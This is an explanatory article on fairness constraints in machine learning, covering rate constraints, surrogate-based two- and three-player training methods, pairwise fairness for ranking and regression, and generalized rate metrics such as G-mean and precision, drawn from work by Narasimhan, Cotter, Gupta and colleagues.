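# Maya Gupta and Colleagues on Pairwise Fairness and Generalized Rate Metrics

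## How is a fairness goal turned into something a model can be trained on?

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies how a model's decisions affect different groups. A lender's model might approve one group more often than another, or reject creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in another. Much of the research covers classifiers, which answer yes or no, and goals that a researcher can write as a limit on a percentage. In 2019, two papers from Google Research extended this work to other models and goals. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) defined fairness for models that put items in order or predict a number. *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics with Three Players* (Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta, 2019) trained classifiers on goals such as equal precision, which involve ratios of simpler quantities.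 Harikrishna Narasimhan, the first author of both papers, wrote them with Andrew Cotter and Maya Gupta, and Serena Wang joined them for the pairwise paper.

At that time, Gupta ran Glass Box, a Google Research team working on machine learning that people can control. She joined Google in 2012 from the University of Washington, where she was an associate professor of electrical engineering, according to her speaker biography for the Sloan Film Summit.

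Gupta described the general idea in a talk in September 2017, at a symposium of Google's People + AI Research group. The record is a listener's live notes, Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning* (2017), which open with a warning about bad paraphrase, so the wording may not be hers. In the notes, people state what they want from a model as a constraint, such as equal accuracy in India and the United States or a new model that changes fewer than 2% of the old one's decisions, and the rest is handled mathematically. Gupta also raised two difficulties. Treating men and women equally requires data on each person's gender, which privacy may rule out, and individuals do not always fit the categories. According to the notes, she is optimistic about machine learning but thinks "we need more work on the steering wheel."

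### Rates and rate constraints

A rate is the share of a given set of examples on which a model makes a given kind of prediction. Take a classifier that accepts or rejects applicants. Its true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants that it accepts. Its false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that it accepts, and its positive prediction rate is the share of all applicants that it accepts. Here are invented figures for two groups:

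| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 100 | 30 of 300 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive prediction rate | 0.45 | 0.225 |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal positive prediction rates. Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt and two co-authors proposed in 2016, requires equal true positive rates. This classifier fails both. Suppose it accepted 80 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B and changed nothing else. Equal opportunity would hold exactly, but group B's positive prediction rate would rise only to 0.275, still far below 0.45. The choice between the goals depends partly on the data. Demographic parity ignores whether applicants were qualified, so one can check it on data without labels. Equal opportunity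 relies on the labels, so it is less attractive where past unfairness may have shaped them.

To train on either goal, one writes it as a rate constraint. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, define this as an upper limit on a weighted sum of positive and negative prediction rates, where each rate can come from a different dataset and no weight is negative. Suppose the true positive rate in group A may exceed that in group B by at most 0.05. That is a subtraction, which the definition seems to forbid, but subtracting an acceptance rate is the same as adding a rejection rate and taking away 1. The constraint becomes

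(share of A's qualified applicants accepted) + (share of B's qualified applicants rejected) ≤ 1.05.

In the table, the sum is 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20, so the classifier violates the constraint by 0.15. A second constraint with the groups swapped covers the opposite case. Training then means finding the model with the lowest error among those that satisfy both constraints.

Cotter and colleagues argue against the alternative of adding penalties for unfairness to the training loss, because someone has to pick the weight of each penalty and the weights interact. By contrast, a requirement of 80% recall (another name for the true positive rate) in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are.

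A constraint can also cause problems if its limit is a percentage of the overall rate. For example, if each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, a model can loosen the limit by making more false positives overall. Cotter and colleagues therefore usually prefer a fixed allowance, such as the 0.05 above.

### Why a rate gives training no direction

Most models learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This does not work on rates, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a classifier accepts applicants who score zero or more, and a qualified applicant in group B scores −0.30. If a small change in the parameters raises that score to −0.29, the classifier still rejects the applicant, and the true positive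 rate in group B is still 60 out of 100. The rate stays flat until some score crosses zero, and then it jumps.

The usual remedy is to train on a surrogate, a substitute function that does have a slope. The most common surrogate is the hinge, max(0, 1 − margin). The margin is the score when the right answer is yes and minus the score when the right answer is no, so correct predictions have positive margins. For the applicant above, the hinge falls from 1.30 to 1.29, and gradient descent can use that change to determine which way to adjust the model.

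The hinge can distort the error rate, because it counts an error with a margin of −4 as 5 when it should count as 1. For example, a model might reject 5 of 100 qualified applicants with margins of −4 and accept the other 95 with margins above 1. If the limit on wrongful rejections is 10%, the model meets it, since its real rate is 5%. But the hinge version of the rate is 25%, so a training program that uses only the hinge will keep sacrificing accuracy to fix a violation that does not exist.

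Comparisons between groups can come out even worse. If a model gives every applicant the same score, it treats the groups identically, and the real sum in the constraint above is exactly 1. But the hinge counts an acceptance as max(0, 1 + score) and a rejection as max(0, 1 − score), which add up to at least 2 for any score. The surrogate constraint, with its limit of 1.05, therefore excludes a perfectly equal model. Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, the preprint of the three-player paper, give this general problem as a reason to use surrogates less, since surrogates can over-constrain a model or leave no model that satisfies the constraints.

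In an earlier paper, *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016), Goh, Cotter and colleagues, including Gupta, used a closer stand-in for the jump at zero. It was a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so no single error can count for more than 1. The ramp is hard to optimize directly, so they solved a series of easier problems, each replacing the ramp with a hinge or a constant that matched it exactly at the current model. This method worked only for linear classifiers, and Cotter and colleagues later called it a bit slow and difficult to scale beyond a handful of constraints.

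### Two players, one of them using the true rates

The later method starts from a standard device, the Lagrangian. Write $g_0(\theta)$ for the training loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $g_i(\theta)$ for the amount by which the model exceeds the limit in constraint $i$. Each constraint gets a weight $\lambda_i$, its Lagrange multiplier, and the whole is

$$g_0(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

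One can treat training as a game between two players, which are update rules in the same program. The first lowers this sum by changing the model, and the second raises it by changing the multipliers.

The useful observation is that only the first player needs slopes. To improve the model, the program must know how each $g_i$ responds to a change in $\theta$, and for that it needs a surrogate. To update a multiplier it needs only the current value of $g_i$, which it can get by counting. So Cotter and colleagues give the surrogate to the model player alone. In its simplest form, one round goes like this:

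1. The program counts acceptances and rejections and works out how far the model is from each real limit.
2. It takes a gradient step on the model, using the loss plus the hinge version of each constraint times its multiplier.
3. It raises the multiplier of every constraint that the model really breaks and lowers the others, though never below zero.
4. From time to time it saves a copy of the model.

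With the figures in the table and a step size of 0.1, the excess of 0.15 raises the multiplier by 0.015. If the gap between the groups later shrinks to 0.03, the model is 0.02 below the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.002. The violation measured with the hinge may still be huge at that point, but it no longer affects how much weight the constraint gets.

In the version with proofs, the loss also gets a weight, all the weights add up to 1, and the multiplier player has to keep its "swap regret" low. Regret measures how much better some alternative would have done in hindsight. Ordinary regret compares the player's choices with the best single choice of weights, while swap regret sets a harder standard by comparing them with every rule of the form "whenever you put weight on this constraint, put it on that one instead". When swap regret is kept low, the average violation of the *real*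 constraints shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The accuracy guarantee is weaker, since it promises only that the result is nearly as accurate as the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. One could prove as much using surrogates for both players. Training may do better in practice because more models satisfy the real constraints than the surrogate ones. For neural networks, the proof also assumes a routine that can nearly minimize any weighted sum of the loss and the surrogates, but Cotter and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent instead.

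Cotter and colleagues tested these methods on seven datasets, three public and four from Google. The clearest case for using true rates for the multipliers is a Google task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business, where the model had to reach 95% recall in each of 16 countries, among other constraints. Both this approach and using the hinge for both players found mixtures of models that met every constraint on the training data. Training error was 17.5% with true rates and 24.1% with the hinge. On test data the errors were 19.8% and 25.4%, but the worst constraint violation was 9.0 percentage points with true rates and 2.8 with the hinge. Across all the datasets, they found the evidence that true rates give better solutions inconclusive, and they saw no consistent benefit from the swap-regret version over the simple one. They still advise against using the hinge for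 both players, because it sometimes did notably worse.

With any version, a constraint met in training may not hold on new data when a group is small. On the Adult census data, where the model predicts who earns more than $50,000, training with an equal opportunity constraint cut the worst violation from 0.080 to 0.018 on the training set. On the test set, it was 0.056 with or without the constraint. The training data included only 345 high earners in the Black group, too few to reliably estimate the rate for new people. The practical advice is to set a somewhat tighter limit than you need.

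### Why the result is a set of models

Gradient descent normally ends with one model, but here it may not settle on one. Suppose training can reach two good models, one with 10% error and a gap of 0.09 between the groups, the other with 14% error and a gap of 0.01, and the limit on the gap is 0.05. The first model's gap is above the limit, so the multiplier rises until the second model scores better. The second model's gap is below the limit, so the multiplier then falls until the first scores better again. Cotter and colleagues saw swings of this kind with a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend.

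The program can solve this problem by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between the two models. The expected gap is then 0.05 and the expected error is 12%. This random mixture is called a stochastic model, and the guarantees apply to it. In its raw form, it consists of every model saved during training, possibly thousands, including poor ones from the early rounds.

"Shrinking" reduces the number of models in the mixture. It uses the recorded error and constraint values of each saved model to look for the drawing probabilities that minimize the average error while keeping the average constraint values within their limits. This is a linear program, so if it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed probabilities. With *m* constraints, at most *m* + 1 of the probabilities at a corner can be above zero. A single constraint therefore needs at most two models, and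 the pair of opposite constraints for equal opportunity needs at most three. If an even draw from all the saved models meets the limits on the training data, the shrunken mixture's average error on that data is no higher than the even draw's.

A mixture can meet the limit on average even if one of its models breaks it, as the first model in the example above does every time the program draws it. The same applicant could also get a yes one day and a no the next. Cotter and colleagues concede that a random decision may feel less fair, and that random models take more memory and are harder to test and debug. They also tried keeping only the saved model with the best balance of error and violation. This choice comes with no guarantee, but on test data it was never worse on both counts than the shrunken mixture from the swap-regret method. Keeping the last model was riskier, since it did strictly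 worse than the best saved model on four of the seven datasets.

### The software

Google announced a public implementation, the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library, in February 2020. Zaldivar (2020), in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*, credits Gupta, among others, with the library and the research behind it, and cites both 2019 papers as extensions of the two-player method. A user writes the goal as ordinary arithmetic on rates, and the library sets up the surrogates and multipliers. Its documentation includes a toy problem with 1,000 simulated examples, 200 of them mislabelled, and a requirement of 90% recall. The model trained with this constraint reaches 89.98% recall, compared with 80.2% without it.

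In the announcement, Zaldivar warns that if one of four groups is much harder to classify, the only way to achieve equal accuracy may be to make the model worse for the other three. He suggests setting a minimum for each group instead, such as 75% accuracy. For small groups, he recommends enforcing the constraints on a separate dataset that contains more of their members. His example is a model that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Only 1.3% of the comments mention a term related to sexuality, but many of those are toxic, and without constraints the model learned to treat the topic itself as a sign of toxicity. Constraining the false positive rates for four sensitive topics lowered those rates significantly, with almost no loss of accuracy.

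The library now looks abandoned. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows 13 open issues, no formal releases and no change to the code since about 2021.

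## How can fairness be stated for a model that ranks items or predicts numbers?

A ranking model scores items and sorts them by score instead of accepting or rejecting each one, so an item's position depends on the other items' scores. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an item with a predicted click probability of 0.6, which can still rank first if every other item scores lower.

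Narasimhan and colleagues get around this by treating a ranking model as a classifier of pairs. The model ranks the first item in a pair above the second when the first item's score minus the second's is positive. The share of a given set of pairs that the model orders correctly is then a rate, like a true positive rate, so the two-player method can train the model with limits on it. The hinge applies to the difference between the two scores instead of to a single score.

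### Pairwise accuracy and the restaurant matrix

The training data consist of queries, each with a list of candidates. Every candidate has a label, which could be a click, a quality rating or a place in a known correct order, and a higher label means that the candidate belongs nearer the top. Only candidates for the same query form pairs. Suppose each candidate also belongs to exactly one of *K* groups. For a scoring function $f$, the accuracy for groups $i$ and $j$ is

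$$A_{i>j} = P\big(f(x) > f(x') \mid y > y',\ x \in G_i,\ x' \in G_j\big).$$

The pairwise accuracy for groups $i$ and $j$ is the share of pairs in which the better item gets the higher score, among pairs whose better item is in group $i$ and whose worse item is in group $j$. With $K$ groups, there are $K \times K$ such accuracies. The accuracy over all pairs is the AUC.

The paper illustrates this with a model that ranks restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones. A cheap restaurant is therefore the better item in each pair:

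| Cheap restaurant | Expensive French | Expensive Mexican | Expensive Chinese | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Mexican | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The model ranks a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one 68% of the time, but a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one only 61% of the time. This gap of 7 percentage points works against Mexican restaurants. The row means weight each entry by the number of pairs it covers.

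### Pairwise equal opportunity and its versions

Pairwise equal opportunity requires every entry of the matrix to have the same value. In practice one allows some difference, such as 0.1 between the highest and lowest entries. Narasimhan and colleagues also define narrower versions, and the restaurant model does better on some than on others:

| Version | What must be equal | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
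| Full | All nine entries | 0.21 |
| Cross-group | The six entries off the diagonal | 0.13 |
| Within-group | The three entries on the diagonal | 0.20 |
| Marginal | The three row means | 0.10 |

The marginal version is for cases where the full matrix is too detailed. With ten groups, the matrix has 100 entries. Some may be calculated from very few pairs, and there may be no useful model that equalizes all 100.

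One reason to separate within-group from cross-group pairs is that their labels can differ in quality. Sports fans and cooks are good at rating sports videos and cooking shows, respectively, but a comparison between a sports video and a cooking show may combine ratings from people with different standards. A music service might therefore require equal accuracy within jazz and within country, and set no limit on comparisons between the two genres.

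Beutel and colleagues give another reason. Suppose a model ranks three items from group A and three from group B for each of two users. One user clicks A1, ranked fourth in the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. The other clicks B1, ranked fourth in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both clicked items ranked above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is the same. But A1 ranked above two of the three group B items, while B1 ranked above none of the group A items.

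Within-group accuracy also doesn't measure how a model ranks members of one group against members of another. If you add ten points to every score in one group, the order within each group stays the same, and so does every within-group accuracy. The cross-group accuracies change because that group's members now rank higher relative to everyone else. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, found a large cross-group gap in a risk score they trained on the COMPAS data, with higher scores for people less likely to reoffend. Within each group, the score ranked people who did not reoffend above violent reoffenders 73.7% of the time for Black defendants and 70.1% for white defendants, which looks slightly better for Black defendants. Across groups, a Black person who did not reoffend outranked a white reoffender only 60.4% of the time, while a white person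 who did not reoffend outranked a Black reoffender 81.3% of the time. The company behind COMPAS had used similar within-group figures to defend its tool against charges of bias.

Marginal accuracy would have shown only part of this disparity because it mixes within-group and cross-group pairs. The two groups' marginal accuracies differed by 0.083, while their cross-group accuracies differed by 0.209.

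### Pairwise statistical parity

All the goals so far depend on labels. Pairwise statistical parity ignores them and requires

$$P\big(f(x) > f(x') \mid x \in G_i,\ x' \in G_j\big) = \kappa$$

for every two different groups. The value of κ is not a free choice. The requirement also holds with the groups swapped, so a French restaurant beats a Mexican one with probability κ and loses to it with probability κ. If scores never tie, one of the two must win, so 2κ = 1 and κ is one half. Equal opportunity has no such fixed value, because $A_{i>j}$ and $A_{j>i}$ describe different pairs and both could be 0.9.

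Parity suits cases where the groups are too different to compare on merit, or where raters lack the expertise to compare them. It holds whenever all groups have the same distribution of scores, but it can also hold when the distributions differ. For example, if everyone in group A scores 5, while half of group B scores 0 and half scores 10, each group wins half the comparisons between the two.

### Predicted numbers and continuous attributes

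The definitions above apply unchanged to a regression model, which predicts a number such as a credit score, because its predictions can be compared directly. There are no queries, so any two examples can form a pair, and a program can sample pairs if there are too many. Most of the definitions assume that a higher prediction is a benefit, as with credit scores, or a penalty, as with a score used to decide whom the police stop. If people mainly want their prediction to be accurate, one can instead add each group's accuracy on pairs where its member has the higher true value to its accuracy on pairs where its member has the lower one, and require the sums to be equal across groups.

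Within-group accuracy is useful when groups get their labels from different communities. Suppose jazz fans give every jazz record four or five stars, while critics use the whole scale for classical music. Errors on classical records will tend to be larger, so a model trained only to minimize squared error may fit those records well but order the jazz records poorly. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the errors. That also means it cannot replace squared error as the training goal, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

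Attributes such as age or income do not divide people into natural groups. Earlier work mostly split these attributes into ranges, but narrow ranges contain few people and wide ones treat everyone inside them alike. Narasimhan and colleagues group the pairs instead. For age, $A_>$ is the accuracy on pairs in which the older person should get the higher score, and $A_<$ is the accuracy on pairs in which the younger person should. Equal opportunity requires $A_> = A_<$.

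This avoids the arbitrary boundaries, but it can detect only a bias in one direction. Suppose a model scores everyone in middle age too low. It will wrongly rank some of them below younger people, which lowers $A_>$, and wrongly rank others below older people, which lowers $A_<$. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the model passes the test.

### Two ways to train

The first formulation maximizes overall accuracy while keeping the gaps small. For cross-group equal opportunity, it is

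$$\max_f\ \mathrm{AUC}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{i>j}(f) - A_{k>l}(f) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \ne j,\ k \ne l.$$

Two groups need two constraints. Three groups have six cross-group accuracies and need 30.

The second formulation, robust optimization, maximizes the lowest value among the AUC and the cross-group accuracies. It doesn't require choosing a limit ε.

Constrained and robust optimization can select different models. Suppose one model has cross-group accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 and an AUC of 0.78, and another has 0.69, 0.69 and 0.70. With ε = 0.01, only the second satisfies the constraints. Robust optimization selects the first because its lowest value is 0.70, compared with 0.69 for the second. Here equality leaves both groups worse off, so choosing between the formulations partly means deciding whether that is acceptable.

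For regression, squared error replaces AUC. Squared error and accuracy are on different scales, so taking the lower of the two makes little sense, and Narasimhan and colleagues used only the constrained form here.

### What was new

Most of the ranking definitions already existed. Beutel and colleagues had defined equivalent accuracies for two groups of recommended items. They compared only clicked items that users engaged with equally after the click, so that clickbait would not count as quality. To get fair labels, they showed a small share of users two randomly chosen items in positions two and three, in random order. Kallus and Zhou's measure, xAUC, is the cross-group accuracy for yes-or-no labels.

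Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019), in *FARE*, proposed pairwise error measures for auditing rankings, including a version of parity. Their counterpart to equal opportunity divides each group's errors by the total number of mixed pairs (those with one item from each group), while pairwise accuracy uses only the mixed pairs in which that group has the better item. The two measures can therefore disagree about whether a model treats the groups equally. Suppose group A has the better item in 80 of 100 mixed pairs, group B has the better item in the other 20, and the model misranks 10 pairs of each kind. Kuhlman and colleagues' measure gives both groups an error rate of 10/100, but the pairwise accuracies are 70/80 = 0.875 for group A and 10/20 = 0.50 for group B.

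Narasimhan and colleagues extended pairwise fairness to regression and continuous attributes, and added a way to train directly on whichever goal the user picks. Beutel and colleagues had earlier added a fixed penalty to the training loss. It penalizes correlation between group membership and the score differences within pairs, but gives the user no control over the trade-off with accuracy. Kallus and Zhou adjusted a model's scores after training.

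Some researchers doubt that error rates are the right thing to equalize. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) notes that pairwise error rates count mistakes between items with very different scores, and that critics think equalizing error rates may mean knowingly making worse decisions for one group. Critics of the alternative, calibration, say that badly unfair decisions can satisfy it.

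### Ties

The condition $y > y'$ excludes pairs of items with the same label. Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps*, object that a system could favour one group in every such pair without affecting the measure. They count these pairs as partial errors.

Scores can also tie. If 20% of comparisons between two groups end in a tie, parity gives each side 0.40 instead of 0.50. Requiring a single κ for all groups then also requires every two groups to tie equally often, which nobody has a reason to want. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2022) study predictions in ordered categories such as "bad", "okay" and "good". They avoid this requirement by comparing only mirror-image probabilities, so each group must beat the other as often as it loses. Their version of equal opportunity is looser in the same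 way, and its largest gap in the restaurant matrix is 0.07 instead of 0.13. A model that puts everybody in the same category satisfies both of their definitions, so the definitions are useful only if the model is also required to be accurate.

In the unpublished draft *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, Nigam, Springael and Sörensen (2026) write that earlier studies of fair ranking assumed rankings had no ties, and that breaking ties arbitrarily can give one group an advantage. Their algorithm starts from a ranking with ties and searches for the closest ranking that satisfies pairwise parity, keeping ties where they help.

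### Does position matter?

The main objection to pairwise measures is that a pair counts the same wherever it is in the list. Suppose two groups of two items are ranked A, B, B, A. The first A ranks above both Bs and the last A ranks below both, so each group is ahead in two of the four mixed pairs and parity holds exactly. But if every query produces this order, group A is always first. Fabris and colleagues show that using the usual pairwise measures amounts to assuming that users look at every rank equally often, which is not how people read search results.

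Exposure-based definitions weight each position by the attention it is assumed to get, then compare the average weight each group receives. *Measuring Group Advantage* (Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2021) uses a weight of 1/*k* for position *k*. In the order A, B, B, A, the A items average (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625 and the B items (1/2 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.417, so group A gets 60% of the exposure. Other definitions make a group's share of exposure proportional to its relevance.

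Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, distinguish group fairness, meaning proportional shares of the good positions, from exposure fairness and pairwise fairness. They consider pairwise fairness most relevant when people are being evaluated and the concern is that less qualified candidates from a privileged group will be ranked above more qualified ones.

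How much the objection matters depends on the list. *Measuring Group Advantage* proves that parity measures of all three kinds reach their best value together if a group's chance of holding a position only rises or only falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The order A, B, B, A breaks that condition because group A holds both the first and last positions. The lower ranks can also matter. In *FARE*, Kuhlman and colleagues mention rankings that determine funding, where an error near the bottom could close an institution. Pairwise measures therefore seem to suit credit scores or college rankings better than a page of search results.

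Pairwise measures can also account for position. Fabris and colleagues weight each error by how visible the wrongly favoured item is. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest selecting or weighting pairs, for example by the order in which users saw the candidates when labelling them. These weights are known before training, so the accuracies remain ordinary rates. But these weights correct for bias in the old labels, not for differences in the attention that items get in the new ranking.

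Focusing on the top of the new ranking is harder. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) count only cross-group pairs in which both items score in, say, the top 10%. The accuracy is the number of correctly ordered top pairs divided by the number of top pairs. Both numbers change with the model, so a limit on the gap between two such ratios is no longer a limit on a weighted sum of rates. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the scores after training.

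## How can a model be trained on a goal that is a ratio or another non-linear function of rates?

Precision is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. Its denominator is the number of applicants the classifier accepts, so it changes with the model, as does the denominator of an accuracy that counts only the pairs at the top of a ranking. In the earlier example of two groups of applicants, the true positive rate always has a denominator of 100, the number of qualified applicants in each group. The classifier's precision is 80 out of 90, or 0.89, in group A and 60 out of 90, or 0.67, in group B. If it accepted another 20 qualified applicants in group B, the numerator and denominator would both rise by 20, and precision would be 80 out of 110, or 0.73.

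A minimum for one group's precision is still an ordinary rate constraint. If TP and FP are the shares of applicants who are true positives and false positives, a precision of at least 0.8 means TP ≥ 0.8 (TP + FP), which is a limit on a weighted sum of rates. Requiring two groups to have equal precision is harder because it limits the difference between two ratios with different denominators, and multiplying out the denominators leaves products of rates.

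### Four non-linear goals

A generalized rate metric is any function of several rates. The table shows four such metrics for the two groups. TPR is the true positive rate, TNR is the share of unqualified applicants that the classifier rejects, and FN is the share of applicants who are false negatives. *p* is the share of all applicants who are qualified, here one third, and p̂ is the share of a group that the classifier accepts.

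| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-mean | √(TPR × TNR) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| F-measure | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| KL-divergence | *p* log(*p*/p̂) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − p̂)) | 0.028 | 0.031 |

The G-mean is useful when one class is rare. If few applicants are qualified, a classifier that rejects everyone can have a low error rate, but its G-mean is zero. The F-measure, common in text retrieval, combines precision and recall. For training, one subtracts either measure from 1 so that lower is better. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups, and the example classifier's precision differs by 0.22 between them. The KL-divergence measures how far a group's acceptance rate is from *p*, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The example classifier's acceptance rate is above *p* for group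 A and below it for group B.

The published formulas contain two misprints. The preprint by Narasimhan and colleagues has *p* instead of 1 − *p* at the start of the second KL term. That would give group A a divergence of −0.036, and a KL-divergence can't be negative. The proceedings version corrects this term. Both versions print FN instead of FP in the predictive parity row of their table of metrics, which turns precision into recall, but the formula in the main text is right.

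### Where surrogates break down

Replacing each rate in the formula with a hinge, the obvious approach, can fail completely for the G-mean. Training minimizes 1 − √(TPR × TNR), and an upper bound on that requires lower bounds on the two rates. The hinge lower bound on TPR counts each qualified applicant as min(1, score). Suppose nine of ten qualified applicants score 2 and the tenth scores −20. The TPR is 0.9, but its hinge version is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1. If the hinge version of TNR is 0.5, the formula contains the square root of −0.55.

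A different surrogate would not help, because the lower bound must be a concave function of the score to keep the training problem convex, and any concave function that isn't constant eventually falls below zero. The KL-divergence has the same problem, since a negative number has no logarithm. Narasimhan and colleagues show how this affects NEMSIS, an earlier method that uses surrogates throughout. Once the average surrogate value is negative, the best value for one of the multipliers is infinite, and training never converges. They believe that earlier users of NEMSIS avoided this by strongly discouraging large negative scores, which can also rule out good models.

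Other methods avoid surrogates by assuming an oracle, a routine that finds a nearly optimal model for any weighted sum of the true rates. This assumption is usually unrealistic unless there are only a few models to choose from or one can accurately estimate each applicant's probability of being qualified.

### Slack variables and three players

The three-player method separates the rates from the non-linear formula. Suppose the goal is to minimize $\psi(R_1, \dots, R_K)$, where each $R_k$ is an error rate of the model with parameters $\theta$. Each rate gets a slack variable $\xi_k$, which takes its place in the formula:

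$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\ \psi(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(\theta) \le \xi_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

If $\psi$ increases with every rate, the best value of each slack variable is the rate itself, so the new problem has the same solution as the original. The rates now appear only in linear constraints, which the two-player method can handle. For rates that should be high, such as TPR in the G-mean, the inequality is reversed.

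With a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

$$\Big[\psi(\xi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \xi_k\Big] + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(\theta).$$

The bracket doesn't contain the model, and the last sum doesn't contain the slack variables. One player can therefore lower the bracket by changing the slack variables while another lowers the sum by changing the model. A third player raises the total by changing the multipliers. As in the two-player method, only the model player uses surrogates. The formula $\psi$ takes slack variables rather than hinge values as inputs, so the quantity under the square root can't be negative.

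### One round of training

Narasimhan and colleagues call the practical version Algorithm 2. Each round has four steps:

1. The program sets the slack variables to the values that minimize the bracket for the current multipliers. For many metrics there is a formula for this.
2. It takes a gradient step on the model, using the hinge version of each rate times its multiplier.
3. It counts the errors that the model made at the start of the round and adds the step size times $R_k - \xi_k$ to each multiplier.
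4. If a multiplier is now negative, or if their sum exceeds a cap, it moves the multipliers to the nearest allowed values.

After *T* rounds, the result is a stochastic model that draws each of the *T* saved models with equal probability.

As an illustration, suppose the goal is to minimize FPR² + FNR², the sum of the squared false positive and false negative rates. For each rate the bracket contains ξ² − λξ, which is lowest when ξ is half of λ. With invented rates, starting multipliers of 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, one round looks like this:

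| | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best slack value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Real rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Rate minus slack | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| New multiplier | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The larger error gains weight, so the next gradient step puts more emphasis on reducing false negatives. If the rates stayed the same, the second multiplier would rise until it reached 0.8, where the slack value equals the rate. This is also the slope of FNR² at 0.4. In effect, the multipliers replace the non-linear goal with a weighted sum of rates, whose weights follow the goal's slopes as the model changes.

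For the KL-divergence, the best slack values are *p*/λ₁ for the share of people accepted and (1 − *p*)/λ₂ for the share rejected, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both are positive whatever value the hinge takes. If group B's acceptance rate stayed at 0.225, its multipliers would settle at 1.48 for acceptances and 0.86 for rejections, so training would push towards accepting more of its members. Group A's would settle at 0.74 and 1.21, so training would push towards accepting fewer of its members.

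The non-linear formula can also be a constraint, such as a limit on each group's KL-divergence. This constraint gets its own multiplier, in addition to the multipliers that tie the slack variables to the rates. The slack player minimizes the weighted constraints instead of $\psi$, and the model player adds the ordinary training loss to its sum.

### Earlier methods in the same form

Three earlier methods are versions of this game, though none of the original papers derived its method this way. Narasimhan was an author of all three papers. In the table, "follow the leader" means choosing the multipliers that would have done best over all the rounds so far.

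| Method | Model step | Multiplier step | Rates used for the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe (2015) | Oracle | Follow the leader | True |
| SPADE (2015) | Gradient step on surrogates | Gradient step | Surrogate |
| NEMSIS (2016) | Gradient step on surrogates | Follow the leader | Surrogate |
| Algorithm 1 | Oracle | Gradient step | True |
| Algorithm 2 | Gradient step on surrogates | Gradient step | True |

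Algorithm 2 differs from SPADE only in the last column, and this difference lets it handle the G-mean and KL-divergence without restricting the model's scores. Algorithm 1 needs the oracle, so it serves mainly to introduce the theory.

### How good is the result?

For a goal without constraints, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the stochastic model $\bar\mu$ from Algorithm 2 satisfies

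$$\psi(R(\bar\mu)) \le \min_{\theta}\, \psi(\tilde R(\theta)) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}}\right),$$

where $\tilde R$ stands for the surrogate rates. The left side is the true value of the goal. The right side is the best value that a single model can reach when hinges replace the rates, plus an error that shrinks as 1/√T. Hinges can greatly overstate a rate, so the best surrogate value may be much worse than the best true value, and the theorem doesn't limit that gap. Algorithm 1 does come with a comparison to the best true value, but only because of the oracle.

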